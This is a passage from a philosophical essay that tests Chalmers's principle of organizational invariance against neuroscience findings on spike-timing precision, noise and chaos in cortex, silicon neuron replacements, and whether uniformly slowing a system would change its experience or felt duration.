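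Desai, Gray and Johnston (2017), in *A Dynamic Clamp on Every Rig*, built such a system around a hobbyist's microcontroller for less than 100 dollars. They timed 51,200 cycles in each of several configurations. With one simulated conductance (how readily current passes through a set of channels), the system ran at almost 100,000 cycles per second. Cycle length varied by less than 2 microseconds, and the current lagged the voltage by about 10 microseconds. With three simulated conductances, the system ran faster than 80,000 cycles per second.

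They then checked whether this was fast enough for the sodium channels that produce the steep rise of a spike. The gates that open these channels respond in less than half a millisecond, and their speed depends on the voltage. The microcontroller used forward Euler, a simple method that assumes the rate of change at the start of a step stays constant throughout it. The method is inaccurate if the rate changes much during a step, and it can fail completely if the step is too long. Suppose a quantity should decay to zero with a time constant of 0.1 milliseconds. With a step of 0.25 milliseconds, forward Euler subtracts 2.5 times the quantity, which makes it negative and larger in magnitude, and the next step makes it larger still.

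Desai and colleagues simulated the sodium current after a sudden change in voltage, a case in which they could also calculate the current exactly. Steps longer than 200 microseconds gave unstable results. Steps between 25 and 200 microseconds were stable but imprecise, and steps shorter than 25 microseconds were generally satisfactory. With 12-microsecond steps that varied in length as much as they did in the real system, the simulated current differed from the exact one by a few percent, and only near its peak.

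Desai and colleagues also connected the system to a model cell, a circuit of resistors and capacitors that imitates a cell's electrical properties. In the test with the largest errors, the injected current was off by as much as 9 picoamperes, out of more than 300. They suspected the amplifier's settings, because an error of half a millivolt in the starting voltage would have produced a discrepancy of the same size and shape. At this speed, the clock may no longer be the largest source of error, though a living neuron is less steady than the model cell.

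Bettencourt, Lillis and White (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Dynamic Clamp*, deliberately introduced errors in simulations and real experiments. They varied the length of the time step, how much it varied from step to step, the delay between reading the voltage and updating the current, and the method for solving the equations. In the simulations, time steps above 0.2 milliseconds drastically changed the shape of spikes but had much less effect on how the firing rate depended on the strength of the input. A chip could therefore match a neuron's firing rate while getting its spikes wrong. The delay was also crucial. The real experiments were substantially more sensitive to all these errors than the simulations, so a chip that passes a test in simulation may still fail in tissue.

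Laboratories now routinely use fast cycles. The system in *Response of gonadotropin‐releasing hormone neurons from female mice to dynamic‐clamp‐simulated GABAergic conductances* took about 21 microseconds per cycle, and the one in *Unraveling the role of asymmetric excitatory and inhibitory synaptic inputs* updated every 25 microseconds. Both cycles are more than 300 times shorter than the 8.1-millisecond limit of our model neuron.

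A faster clock does not fix errors in the transducers. *Single electrode dynamic clamp with StdpC* explains that many systems measure the voltage and inject the current through the same electrode. The electrode's resistance and capacitance distort the measured voltage, so the computer calculates the next current from a wrong value. Chalmers's chip would need transducers that avoid this distortion. It would also need transducers for chemicals, which the dynamic clamp does not attempt to provide.

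A computed current that is correct only on average is not enough. *Dynamic Clamp* (Economo, Fernandez and White, 2010) describes an experiment in which a drug blocked one of a neuron's sodium currents and the dynamic clamp replaced it with a computed version. The cell's voltage oscillations returned when the simulated channels opened and closed at random, as real channels do, but not when the computer used equations without randomness. The "right input-output function" for such a neuron is therefore a set of probabilities, and a chip has to reproduce the neuron's variability as well as its typical response.

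### Electronic neurons in living circuits

The dynamic clamp can also connect whole model neurons to living ones. *The dynamic clamp comes of age*, by Prinz, Abbott and Marder, reviews experiments with such hybrid circuits. According to the encyclopedia article *Dynamic clamp*, a computer can create an artificial synapse by detecting a spike in one cell and injecting into another the current that a synapse would have produced. It can also cancel a real synapse's effect by injecting the opposite current.

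*Slow Noise in the Period of a Biological Oscillator Underlies Gradual Trends* describes experiments in which a living neuron and a model neuron inhibited each other through connections that a computer updated every 100 microseconds. In one experiment the living cell had a period of about 559 milliseconds and the model cell about 546, so each update took less than a five-thousandth of a cycle. Even so, the timing between the cells drifted gradually and sometimes changed abruptly. The paper traces these changes to slow noise in the living cell's period. This complicates any comparison between a chip and what the neuron would have done, because the neuron does not keep a constant rhythm.

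Szűcs, Varona and colleagues (2000), in *Interacting Biological and Electronic Neurons Generate Realistic Oscillatory Rhythms*, built an analog neuron that imitated cells from a small circuit controlling rhythmic movements in the lobster's stomach. When they connected it to living cells from this circuit whose joint rhythm was impaired, the characteristic rhythm returned, whether the electronic neuron's own oscillations were regular or irregular. Because the circuit tolerated such different behavior from its electronic member, a restored rhythm is weak evidence that an electronic neuron exactly matches a living one.

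In *Feedback Inhibition Controls Spike Transfer in Hybrid Thalamic Circuits* (2002), Le Masson, Renaud-Le Masson and colleagues used living and artificial parts to build a version of a circuit in the thalamus, a part of the brain that relays signals from the senses to the cortex. They varied the strength of an inhibitory feedback loop between the living and artificial parts. Above a critical strength, the circuit tended to oscillate, and its output spikes no longer followed the simulated signals from the eye. Below it, the circuit could relay those signals. Small errors in an artificial part could therefore matter a great deal if they pushed a circuit past such a threshold, but very little if the circuit were far from one.

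### Solid-state neurons without a clock

A chip can be analog and run without a clock. In *Optimal solid state neurons* (2019), Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues designed analog circuits whose continuously varying currents and voltages play the role of those in a neuron. The circuits have no ticks, so they cannot round an input's timing to the wrong tick. The remaining problem is to make each circuit respond as a particular neuron does.

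The team studied neurons from the hippocampus and from a brainstem region that controls breathing, in slices of rat brain. They injected a complicated series of currents into each cell and recorded its voltage. A computer then searched for circuit settings that reproduced just under one second of the recording, and the team tested these settings on later stretches and on other currents, 60 series in all. The fitted circuits' predicted voltages agreed with those of the living cells by 94 to 97 percent.

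Agreement on spikes was much lower. The team measured it with a coincidence factor, which scores how often spikes in two recordings line up, corrected for chance matches. It was 29 and 43 percent in the two reported hippocampal tests, and 71 and 56 percent in the two for the breathing neuron. The two kinds of score can differ this much because spikes are brief. If a predicted spike comes a few milliseconds late, the voltages disagree for only a few milliseconds, which hardly changes the average over the whole recording. But the other cells in a brain respond mainly to spikes, so the spike score is more relevant to a replacement.

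Part of the discrepancy may come from the living cells. Abu-Hassan and colleagues note that under a constant current, random fluctuations shift the times of a neuron's spikes, so its response is not fully reproducible. A score of 100 percent is therefore not the right target. To find out how much of the mismatch came from the circuits, one would need to give each neuron the same current again and measure how well its spikes coincided across the two trials. Without that comparison, we can't conclude from these scores that the circuits matched the neurons as closely as the neurons' repeated responses would match each other.

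The test also left out much of what a replacement would have to do. The team compared living cells with a computer solution of the circuit's equations and never connected a chip to the tissue. When they compared a simpler chip with its own equations, the spikes slipped slightly out of step and then recovered. In the experiments on living cells, they injected current directly into the cell body and used drugs to block signals from other neurons. In a living brain, most signals arrive on a neuron's branches, which can generate spikes of their own, and the team says the circuit would need a second compartment to represent them. The results support the idea that silicon can imitate a neuron's electrical behavior, but they fall far short of demonstrating a chip with the right input-output function.

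### If no chip gets it exactly right

Chalmers considers the possibility that no silicon chip could do a neuron's job, perhaps because what neurons do is uncomputable. He sees little evidence for this, but says it would not affect his argument, because the principle applies only to isomorphs. He makes the same reply to Searle's suggestion that replacing neurons with silicon might gradually paralyze the patient. A paralyzed patient doesn't have the original organization, so the principle doesn't cover this case.

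Chalmers treats merely practical obstacles differently. The skull might not have enough room for silicon parts to do their work, for example, but he sees no reason why this should count against the thought experiment. Gradual replacement would surely be possible between some pairs of systems, and it would be arbitrary for the principle to hold only for those.

The errors of a clocked chip do not fit neatly into either category. Engineers can always try to shorten the tick, which makes the errors look like a practical obstacle. But no tick has zero length, so a chip that rounds time to its ticks cannot copy a rule whose outcome depends on arbitrarily small differences in time. A digital chip like the one Chalmers describes can therefore be an isomorph only if the principle allows small differences in timing. Silicon isomorphs may still be possible even if it does not, because a clockless analog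 chip would avoid the problem.

Chalmers can therefore reply that an imperfect chip is irrelevant, but he can't count every imperfection as a failure. If he did, his own series of half-silicon brains would contain no isomorphs, and the fading qualia argument would not apply to them unless he replaced the digital chips with something else. He needs to say how much error a duplicate may have. His requirement that the grain be fine enough to determine behavior suggests how to set that limit, but does not give it in milliseconds.

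The reply also makes it harder to use the principle to decide whether an actual machine is conscious. Suppose that engineers simulate a person's brain on an ordinary clocked computer, and the simulation talks and acts like the person. To conclude from the principle that the simulation has the person's experiences, the engineers would have to establish that it is an isomorph. That requires showing that its parts respond as the neurons would have, including in circumstances that never arose during testing. Abu-Hassan and colleagues needed 60 series of currents to test one cell's response to one kind of input, and even then the spikes often failed to coincide.

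If the engineers could not establish a match, they could not use the principle to determine whether the machine was conscious. The principle does not imply that a system with a slightly different organization lacks experience, or that its experience is slightly different. Proving that no clocked machine is an isomorph would remove the engineers' best argument that the machine was conscious, but would not show that it was unconscious.

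The engineers could try to apply the fading qualia argument to near-copies. A person with a few misplaced spikes could still be rational, so it would be just as strange for that person's experience to fade to almost nothing while they went on describing bright uniforms and a throbbing headache. But the argument would be somewhat weaker, because a near-copy's processing, unlike an exact isomorph's, differs from the original's, and a critic could claim that the difference matters. The engineers would have to argue that errors of that kind and size are too small to affect experience, which does not follow from the principle itself.

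An exact standard would also create difficulties for ordinary brains. Chalmers describes the functional properties of neurons as only "reasonably robust", and a neuron given the same current twice can spike at different times. If differences of that size changed a system's organization, the principle could not guarantee that a person would have the same experience on two occasions that differed only in this noise.

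## How closely must timing match for two systems to share an organization?

If the right level of organization is the one that determines behavior, a difference in timing matters when it changes what the system would do. An engineer could test how accurate a replacement must be by shifting a neuron's spikes slightly and checking whether the person keeps the same abilities and dispositions. The acceptable shift would vary across the brain, because some parts rely on much finer timing than others. The test would also have to cover learning, since a person's dispositions include what they would do after practice. A chip that left someone's conversation unchanged but stopped them from learning new tunes would change their organization at the level Chalmers specifies.

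### Timing that affects behavior

Hearing is an extreme case, because people locate sounds partly by the interaural time difference, the gap between a sound's arrival at one ear and at the other. Thavam (2018), in *Identification of the Smallest Perceivable Interaural Time Differences*, varied seven features of the sounds and the test to find the smallest gap that people can detect. With half-second bursts of low-frequency noise, it averaged 7.0 microseconds for nine trained listeners and 17.7 for 52 untrained ones. Brughera, Dunai and Hartmann (2013), in *Human interaural time difference thresholds for sine tones*, found that four listeners did best with tones between 700 and 1,000 hertz. Above that range, the smallest detectable gap grew faster than exponentially with frequency.

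A trained listener whose replacement parts lost all timing differences of 10 microseconds would fail a test they used to pass, so they would no longer have the same organization at Chalmers's level. But that doesn't mean every part must be accurate to 7 microseconds, because the brain can combine signals from many nerve fibers. Suppose chips register inputs only at the ticks of a 100-microsecond clock that runs independently of the inputs. Two inputs 7 microseconds apart will seem simultaneous 93 percent of the time and 100 microseconds apart the other 7 percent. Every measurement is wrong, but the average is 7 microseconds. If the chips always delivered one ear's signals 7 microseconds late, however, averaging would not remove the error.

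Consistent errors also matter for learning. At many synapses, the connection strengthens if the sending cell repeatedly fires just before the receiving cell, and weakens if it fires just after. The effect usually disappears when the spikes are more than a few tens of milliseconds apart, although the window varies between types of synapse. Suppose a neuron tends to fire 2 milliseconds before its neighbor, and a chip that replaces it fires 3 milliseconds late. The chip's spike then comes 1 millisecond after the neighbor's. One late spike would hardly matter, since these changes typically build up over dozens of pairings, but a chip that was always late would steadily weaken a connection that the neuron would have strengthened.

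Over longer intervals, cortical tissue can learn durations as well as order. *Dean Buonomano explores the concept of time in neuroscience and physics* (Middlebrooks, 2025) describes experiments in which Buonomano and colleagues trained cultured brain slices with pulses of light. Groups of neurons in the slices learned to predict when the pulses would come.

### How well neurons repeat themselves

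It is unclear how much exact spike times matter in much of the cortex. Neuroscientists still debate whether neurons convey information by how many spikes they fire or by when they fire them, as *Clustering and control for adaptation uncovers time-warped spike time patterns* notes. But researchers can measure how closely a neuron repeats its own timing, which gives some idea of how much precision the rest of the brain could rely on.

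Mainen and Sejnowski (1995), in *Reliability of Spike Timing in Neocortical Neurons*, repeatedly injected the same current into single neurons in slices of rat cortex. When the current was constant for 0.9 seconds, the time of the first spike had a standard deviation of 0.62 milliseconds across trials. For the last spike, the standard deviation was 31 milliseconds, because small variations in the intervals between spikes had added up. When the current fluctuated, as a neuron's normal input does, spikes usually repeated to within 1 or 2 milliseconds for the whole trial, and sometimes to less than 1. The fluctuations kept triggering spikes at the same moments, so timing errors mostly did not accumulate.

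Mainen and Sejnowski blocked the synapses with drugs, so their results show how reliably a cell turns a given current into spikes. In a living brain the current itself would vary, partly because synapses often fail to pass signals on. Even so, some cortical cells fire very precisely in active animals. Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015), in *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, recorded from mice using their whiskers to feel objects. More than 70 percent of the spikes came in millisecond-scale periods after a whisker touched something. The responses also varied less than if each cell had fired at random at its average rate.

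### The argument from noise

Chalmers discusses small errors in his reply to the objection that cognition may depend on continuous quantities. He points out that a discrete model can approximate a continuous process as closely as one likes. If the process is chaotic, even a tiny remaining error could eventually have large effects, so he concedes that a discrete simulation might behave differently from the brain on a given occasion. But brains are noisy, and he finds it implausible that they need the tenth decimal place of any quantity to work properly. The simulation will still do something that the brain "might have produced had background noise been a little different", and he thinks artificial intelligence needs nothing more.

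The same argument applies to time. If noise already shifts a neuron's spikes by a millisecond from one occasion to the next, a chip that shifts them by another hundredth of a millisecond seems harmless. Chalmers accepts that this could turn out to be wrong, and says that one discovery that would refute his computational view of the mind is that the mind depends on infinitely precise quantities.

Small disturbances do spread in the cortex. In *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, London, Roth and colleagues (2010) used recordings from the touch-processing cortex of living rats to estimate the effect of one extra spike in one neuron. They found that it causes about 28 additional spikes in the cells that receive its signals. By their analysis, this amplification makes a cell's voltage vary by 2.2 to 4.5 millivolts independently of any stimulus. They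 concluded that these variations carry no information and that the cortex probably relies mainly on firing rates.

Nolte, Reimann and colleagues (2019), in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos*, simulated a piece of rat cortex with 31,346 neurons and about 36 million synapses, including random events such as synapses failing to release their chemical signal. They saved the state of the simulation and resumed it twice with different random numbers. Within 20 milliseconds, the neurons' voltages in the two runs differed by more than half as much as in two unrelated runs. With identical random events in both runs, adding one spike to one neuron still made the runs diverge, though more slowly. A weak current that moved most spikes by less than 0.05 milliseconds eventually made them diverge to a similar degree.

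In newer experiments on awake mice, Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2026), in *Critical scaling of novelty in the cortex*, used light to make single neurons in the visual cortex fire, usually adding one to seven spikes. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15 percent of the other recorded neurons fired more, whereas earlier studies had estimated that a spike influences fewer than 1 percent of nearby cells. A machine-learning program could use the other neurons' activity to identify which of several cells had been stimulated. Its accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 10 to 25 percent by chance, and it worked only while the stimulation lasted. The stimulation did not change how variable the other cells' spike counts were relative to their average.

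Ribeiro's method cannot show whether exact spike times changed permanently, because it measures activity in steps of 22 milliseconds. But the brief effect is compatible with the chaos in the simulation, because a disturbed circuit can follow a different path from then on without keeping any readable trace of the disturbance.

A few spikes can also affect behavior. Houweling and Brecht found that rodents can detect the electrical stimulation of a single cortical neuron, according to *Simultaneous stability and sensitivity in model cortical networks is achieved through anti-correlations*. The stimulation consisted of a rapid train of spikes, so the finding does not show that one spike would be enough.

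These results support Chalmers's conclusion, although he is wrong if he means that noise makes small errors disappear. A chip's slight mistake could change nearly every later spike in the surrounding circuit, but the circuit's own noise would also have changed them, typically sooner. A person with the chip in their brain would have different thoughts than they would have had without it, but the same would be true if a few synapses had released neurotransmitter at different moments.

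The argument from noise allows larger timing errors in some states of the brain than in others. Nolte and colleagues found that even a weak input from the thalamus could briefly overcome the chaos in a simulated circuit and make its neurons' spikes reliable to the millisecond. At such moments, a chip that fires 5 milliseconds late does something the neuron it replaced would almost never do. Without such input, the same delay might fall well within the neuron's ordinary variation.

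Chalmers's phrase "might have produced" is also too weak. A coin that always lands heads produces a sequence that a fair coin might have produced, but it is not a fair coin. Similarly, if a neuron in a certain state fires three times out of ten, a chip that never fires in that state does, on each occasion, something the neuron might have done, but over many occasions it fires too rarely.

### The same sequence or the same range

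A duplicate can match a noisy brain in two ways. It could go through the same sequence of events as the original, spike for spike, whenever it starts in the same state and receives the same inputs. Or it could have the same possible sequences as the original, with the same probabilities.

The second standard requires a small change to the CSA. Each rule must give the probabilities of a part's possible next states instead of a single next state, and Chalmers says that simple changes to his definitions are enough to handle probabilistic machines. Suppose two inputs 10 milliseconds apart are not quite enough to make the model neuron fire, but noise makes it fire anyway on three out of ten such occasions. A chip with the same range must also fire on about three out of ten, though not necessarily the same three.

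The probabilities must also match for combinations of parts. If two neurons have independent noise and each fires on 30 percent of occasions, they fire together on 9 percent. Two chips that make the same errors because they share a clock might fire together on 30 percent. Each chip would pass a test on its own, but a third cell that needs both inputs would fire more than three times as often as it should.

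Two systems can share an organization without going through the same sequence of states. Even a single brain returned to an earlier state would not repeat itself, and Chalmers's definition allows two noisy systems to follow the same rules while chance leads them through different states. Isomorphs have to be in corresponding states only at the time in question, so their histories before and after it need not match. Once two copies have diverged, the principle no longer implies that they have the same experiences. This is the right result, since one may be thinking about the headache while the other watches the game.

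A clocked copy could produce the same sequence as the brain only by luck. It could have nearly the same range of sequences, provided its ticks are short, its noise is realistic and its errors do not produce coincidences that neurons would not have. Rounding would still make some of its probabilities slightly wrong.

The dancing qualia argument also needs some repair if brains are noisy. Chalmers says that after the switch is flipped, the subject's organization evolves just as it would have otherwise. In a chaotic brain it would not, because the silicon circuit's noise would soon lead to different spikes everywhere. But if the two circuits have the same range, flipping the switch does not change the probability of anything the subject might go on to do, including exclaiming that the apple has changed color. The argument needs only that the subject fails to notice a large change, not that their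 thoughts follow exactly the same course.

A backup circuit that receives the same signals as the neural circuit will still drift away from it if each has its own noise, particularly if the circuits are large enough to amplify small differences internally. Flipping the switch would then replace the neural circuit's current state with a different one, and the subject might notice the jump for reasons unrelated to silicon. Chalmers also describes a version in which the backup is cut off from the brain until the flip, and says only that a few details would change. In a noisy brain, the drift would be considerably worse in this version. The simplest solution is to copy the neural circuit's state into the backup just before flipping the switch, which seems legitimate in a thought experiment that already assumes perfect surgery.

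### Errors that add up

An error too small to matter in one chip might matter in a brain full of them. If each chip produced one wrong spike per day, a brain of a hundred billion chips would produce more than a million wrong spikes every second, but the brain already tolerates far more error than that. According to Nolte and colleagues, a spike arriving at a single synapse between certain large cortical cells triggers a release about half the time in slices, and perhaps only a tenth of the time in a living animal. One wrong spike per day is tiny compared with a neuron's own unreliability, and if the errors are independent, this remains true however many neurons are replaced.

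The same holds for small random errors in timing. If a neuron's spike times vary with a standard deviation of 1 millisecond, and its replacement adds an independent error of 0.1 milliseconds, the total standard deviation is √(1² + 0.1²), or about 1.005 milliseconds, which is half a percent larger than before. The increase for each neuron is the same whether engineers replace one neuron or all of them.

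Errors that all go in the same direction do not average out across cells. Suppose each chip is 0.01 milliseconds late, which is a hundredth of the neuron's normal variation and would be hard to detect in a single cell. When N cells with independent noise respond to the same event, their average spike time varies by only 1/√N milliseconds. For 10,000 cells this variation is 0.01 milliseconds, the same size as the delay. For a million cells, the delay is ten times larger than the variation. The delay, 10 microseconds, is also more than the trained listeners needed to tell that a sound had reached one ear before the other.

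Delays also build up along a chain. A signal that passes through 50 chips, each 0.1 milliseconds late, arrives 5 milliseconds late. If the chips' errors were instead random and independent, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1 milliseconds, the total error would have a standard deviation of only about 0.7 milliseconds. A strong outside signal may stop either kind of error from accumulating by resetting the timing, as the fluctuating current did in Mainen and Sejnowski's neurons.

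This creates a problem for gradual replacement. If each chip only has to be close to the neuron it replaces, each system in the series may be close to the one before it even though the last is far from the first. Chalmers considers the objection that the fading qualia argument is a slippery slope, like arguing that a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap. He replies that he accepts a continuum between full experience and none, and rejects the intermediate cases because rational beings aren't massively mistaken about their experiences. But this reply works only if functioning stays the same along the series. If small errors accumulate until they impair the subject's thinking, the subject is no longer rational in the way the argument requires.

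Engineers would therefore have to compare each system in the series with the original person, and test the chips in groups as well as singly. One reasonable standard would be the neuron's own variability. A chip would pass if nobody could tell its responses from another set of recordings of the same neuron, even when they also looked at the neuron's neighbors. This assumes that the neuron's variability is noise. Mainen and Sejnowski thought that irregular firing in the cortex might reflect information. If so, some of the variation between repeated recordings would be a response to unnoticed inputs, which the engineers would have to control before using the variation as a tolerance.

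### Approximate isomorphs

A clocked copy of a brain would probably have slightly different probabilities from the original, so the principle would cover the copy only if it were extended to approximate isomorphs. Under the extended principle, systems with nearly the same organization, in nearly the same states, would have nearly the same experiences.

Chalmers's arguments may support this version better than the exact one. The dancing qualia argument rules out only differences large enough for the subject to notice. Chalmers gives the example of a dark red and a slightly darker red, with nine shades between them and no two neighboring shades distinguishable. An isomorph could see one of these reds where the original person saw the other, and ten successive exchanges could lead from one to the other without a noticeable change at any step. He thinks such small differences are possible but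 unlikely, because it would be arbitrary for the laws of nature to allow slight inversions and no larger ones. So the thought experiment rules out the larger differences, and he then appeals to the simplicity of the laws to conclude that isomorphs have exactly the same experience.

If two systems have exactly the same organization, it is odd for their experiences to differ, since no difference in organization could explain it. This reasoning does not extend to approximate isomorphs, because their organizations differ slightly and a slight difference in experience would not be odd. For example, a person whose chips blurred small differences between shades of red might see the shades as more alike and would then be worse at telling them apart.

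His arguments still count against a large difference in experience between near-copies. A critic might reply that the slight difference in processing could allow the subject to form new beliefs. This may seem especially plausible in a chaotic brain, where almost every spike will soon be different. But noise makes similar differences in everyone's brain all the time, and people don't start believing that they are going blind as a result. If the chips' errors are like noise, they make that belief no more probable. The reply is stronger when the errors are systematic, since these could change the subject's beliefs in ways that noise would not.

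Chalmers also argues against sudden jumps in experience on the ground that fundamental laws are continuous. If he is right, some timing error must be small enough to leave experience almost unchanged, but it doesn't follow that a tenth of a millisecond is. He notes that in some physical systems a small change in one quantity produces a large change in another, even though the relationship is continuous. To rule out such a steep relationship between timing and experience, he has to rely on the premise that rational people would notice a large change in their experience.

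This premise is weakest for experiences the subject is not attending to. Chalmers concedes that an inversion at the edge of the visual field could go unnoticed. He finds this unattractive, because experience would then depend on organization when a person attended to it and on something else when they did not. But if a chip's timing errors changed the processing of the visual periphery, a difference in experience there could still be due to organization. The person might not notice or report the difference, and tests of ordinary behavior might miss it. An engineer would have to measure the timing inside that part of the brain to know whether the copy was close enough.

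## Would experience change if the whole system ran slower or kept stopping?

A late spike causes trouble because it is late relative to the events around it. A time-scaled copy avoids this problem because all its delays change by the same factor. Chalmers allows isomorphs to run at different speeds, so his principle implies that the copy has the same kind of experience as the original. He acknowledges that his main argument does not quite establish this.

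### The exception for speed

The dancing qualia argument requires installing a circuit from one isomorph in the head of another. Chalmers points out that we can't expect everything to work normally after this swap if one isomorph runs much faster than the other. Suppose a silicon isomorph runs 100 times slower than a living brain. A visual circuit that needs 50 milliseconds in the brain needs 5 seconds in the isomorph, so a person fitted with the slow circuit might put down an apple before the circuit had finished processing its color. The slow circuit would also respond wrongly to its inputs, as our model neuron did when we slowed it but not its inputs.

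Chalmers's solution is to run the experiment on a slowed-down or speeded-up version of the system. For example, engineers could slow the person's whole brain by a factor of 100 and then replace one of its circuits with the slow silicon one. This compares two materials at the same speed, so it doesn't rule out that a change of speed might itself invert experience, so that someone who sees red at normal speed would see blue at a hundredth of it. Chalmers replies that it would be "quite arbitrary" for speed to have this effect when nothing else could.

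| Comparison | Support for the claim that experience stays the same |
|---|---|
| Neurons and silicon, both at ordinary speed | The dancing qualia argument |
| Neurons and silicon, both 100 times slower | The same argument, run on a slowed brain |
| One brain at ordinary speed and at a hundredth of it | The charge of arbitrariness alone |
| Neurons at ordinary speed and silicon 100 times slower | The dancing qualia argument for the change of material, and the charge of arbitrariness for the change of speed |

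At low speed, the argument also depends on the slowed brain having experience. If it had none, exchanging its circuits would cause no loss of experience that could go unnoticed. The argument would still show that material makes no difference at that speed, but it would allow every slow system to be unconscious. It therefore leaves open more than the color inversion that Chalmers mentions.

Chalmers groups speed with another possible exception, a dependence on history. Perhaps someone born in the Southern Hemisphere sees green where a physical twin born in the North sees red. Chalmers has a good reason to reject this, because the distant past would have to affect present experience without working through anything in the person's physical structure or surroundings. That reason doesn't apply to speed, which is a present physical feature of the system.

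The charge of arbitrariness also assumes that absolute durations are not part of a system's organization. If they are, a change of speed is a change of organization, and it is not arbitrary for experience to change too. The charge is stronger against a law with a sharp threshold. If red experiences became blue at exactly a third of ordinary speed, we would need some explanation of why the change happened there. It would be less strange for experience to vary smoothly with speed.

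Comparisons between animals provide a little evidence that consciousness does not need one particular speed. Mogensen's *Welfare and Felt Duration* (2025) reviews measurements of the rate at which a flickering light starts to look steady. The rate is about 60 flickers per second for humans, 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, and between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies. If all these animals are conscious, experience is compatible with perceptual systems of very different speeds. But these animals also differ in ways other than speed, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of speed.

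### Slowing everything together

There is a stronger argument that speed is irrelevant, which does not require splicing a slow circuit into a fast brain. Suppose engineers can adjust the speed of an entire silicon isomorph, and that it is conscious at ordinary speed. Its body and the basketball game it is watching are simulations that run on the same machine, so they slow down with it. (A real game would be harder to slow. For a falling ball to look normal to a spectator running at a hundredth of ordinary speed, gravity would have to be 10,000 times weaker.)

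The engineers reduce the speed by 1 percent at a time, reaching a hundredth of the original speed after about 460 steps. The system goes through the same states in the same order at every speed. It forms the same beliefs about the game and complains about its headache in the same words.

Suppose the slowest system has no experience. Then either a single 1 percent change in speed removes all experience, or experience fades along the series. If it fades, a system in the middle has only a mild twinge but sincerely complains of a throbbing headache, although its reasoning is unimpaired. This is the fading qualia argument applied to speed, and it has the same weaknesses as the original.

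A similar argument applies to inverted experience. Suppose the system sees red at ordinary speed and blue at a hundredth of that speed. If engineers switched between the two speeds while the system looked at an apple, its experience would change back and forth without the system noticing. The engineers replace nothing, and every part keeps its state and connections, so the objection that changing the whole system at once creates a new subject seems weaker here than it does when half the brain is exchanged.

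Chalmers does not make this argument, but his premises seem to support it. If it works, he need not rely on arbitrariness alone to rule out a large change in color or intensity. A critic can still say that the evidence for the premises comes from people whose brains all run at roughly the same speed. We have never met a rational subject running at a hundredth of that speed, so we can't check whether such a subject is usually right about its experiences. But we have never met one made of silicon either, so a critic who accepts the extrapolation for silicon would need a reason to reject it for speed.

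### Could the subject notice the change in length?

The argument seems to leave out how long an experience feels, the most obvious thing that slowing might affect. At a hundredth of ordinary speed, an hour-long headache lasts 100 hours. Perhaps colors look the same and the pain is just as intense, but the headache feels longer.

The subject would have no way to detect the slowdown. People notice unusual durations by comparing things that happen at different speeds, such as a clock and their own train of thought. In the slowed system, the clock, the subject's thoughts and the processes that form its memories all slow by the same factor. Mogensen remarks that if time itself slowed down, we would slow down with it and presumably would not notice.

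Chalmers's premise that a subject would notice large changes in experience is much less plausible for length than for color. The subject's failure to notice any difference is therefore weaker evidence that the headache does not feel longer. A person looking at an apple can compare how it looks now with how it looked a moment ago, and it would be strange if red turned to blue without their noticing. The length of an experience does not appear at any single moment in the way color does, so the subject can judge it only by using memories and internal clocks, all of which have slowed down too.

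Even for ordinary people, judgments of duration are an uncertain guide to how long something feels. Mogensen distinguishes judged duration, which is a belief about how much time has passed, from felt duration, which is the conscious experience of time passing at a certain rate. He cites research using sounds of up to half a minute, in which people's reports that time was passing quickly or slowly were unrelated to their estimates of how long the sound lasted. Judgments of duration are therefore a much weaker basis for an argument than people's reports of whether an apple looks red or blue.

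The premise gives us reason to think that the slowed system makes the same judgments about a pain of the same intensity, but it therefore can't settle whether felt duration stays the same when the speed changes. To answer that, we need to know what felt duration is.

### What felt duration might be

Mogensen considers two theories he finds attractive. According to the cognitivist theory, developed by Valtteri Arstila and Ian Phillips, an event feels long or short depending on its speed relative to our own thinking. This could explain why people in accidents, whose thoughts speed up on this theory, say that time slowed down. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, said that a few seconds seemed like five minutes. If thoughts and events slow down equally, their relative speed stays the same, so on this theory felt duration does too.

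The other theory is Carla Merino-Rajme's quantum theory of felt duration, where "quantum" refers to discrete frames of experience, like those of a film. According to this theory, how long an event feels depends on the number of frames in the experience of it. Some researchers connect these frames with a brain rhythm of 8 to 12 cycles per second. If they are right, a frame that lasts about a tenth of a second in a living brain would last about 10 seconds in a copy running at a hundredth of the speed. The copy would still have the same number of frames per event, so this theory also implies that the headache would not feel any longer.

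Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, denies that a stretch of experience has an intrinsic felt length to preserve. He thinks the nearest thing is its retrospective apparent duration, roughly how long it seems to have lasted when the subject looks back on it. He argues that if a single subjective measure applied to the whole stream of experience, an illusion that lengthened apparent duration in one of the senses should lengthen it in the others too. But when an unusual sound seems to last longer than it did, a light flickering at the same time does not seem to flicker more slowly. On Lee's view, the slowed subject would presumably look back on the headache as an hour long, just as the original did, because its memories and judgments are the same.

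All three accounts suggest that uniform slowing would not affect felt duration, insofar as felt duration exists. None was designed to answer this question, but their agreement is encouraging for Chalmers.

Views differ more on how bad the headache would be. Bostrom and Yudkowsky, in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, propose a principle of subjective rate of time, which holds that where the duration of an experience matters morally, we should count its subjective duration. In their example, quoted in Tomasik's *Sentience and clock speed* (2011), an upload (a computer simulation of a person's brain) runs 1,000 times faster than the original. The upload would see the outside world as 1,000 times slower and have almost 17 minutes of mental life in one second on our clocks. Their principle implies that a headache lasting that second would matter as much as a 17-minute headache in a person.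 By the same reasoning, our slowed system's four-day headache would matter only as much as an hour-long one.

Lee imagines a choice between two equally intense painful sessions, each an hour long by the clock. In one of them, the brain will run twice as fast. He says common sense favors the ordinary session, because the other would be like two hours of pain. But he thinks that if experience has no intrinsic felt length, it is hard to say what makes the amount of pain greater in the faster session.

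Mogensen rejects one of the main arguments for counting subjective duration. He imagines that engineers record everything that happens in a woman's nervous system over her life and then simulate it repeatedly. The simulations perform exactly the same computations, but some finish in less than an hour and others take decades. Many people conclude that all of these lives must contain the same amount of good and bad experience because the subject can't tell them apart. Mogensen objects that we can compare two lives moment by moment only after deciding which moments correspond. If we match them by the clock, the lives are easy to tell apart, because one subject may be a child when the other is an old woman. If we match them by subjective time, we have assumed that subjective time is what counts.

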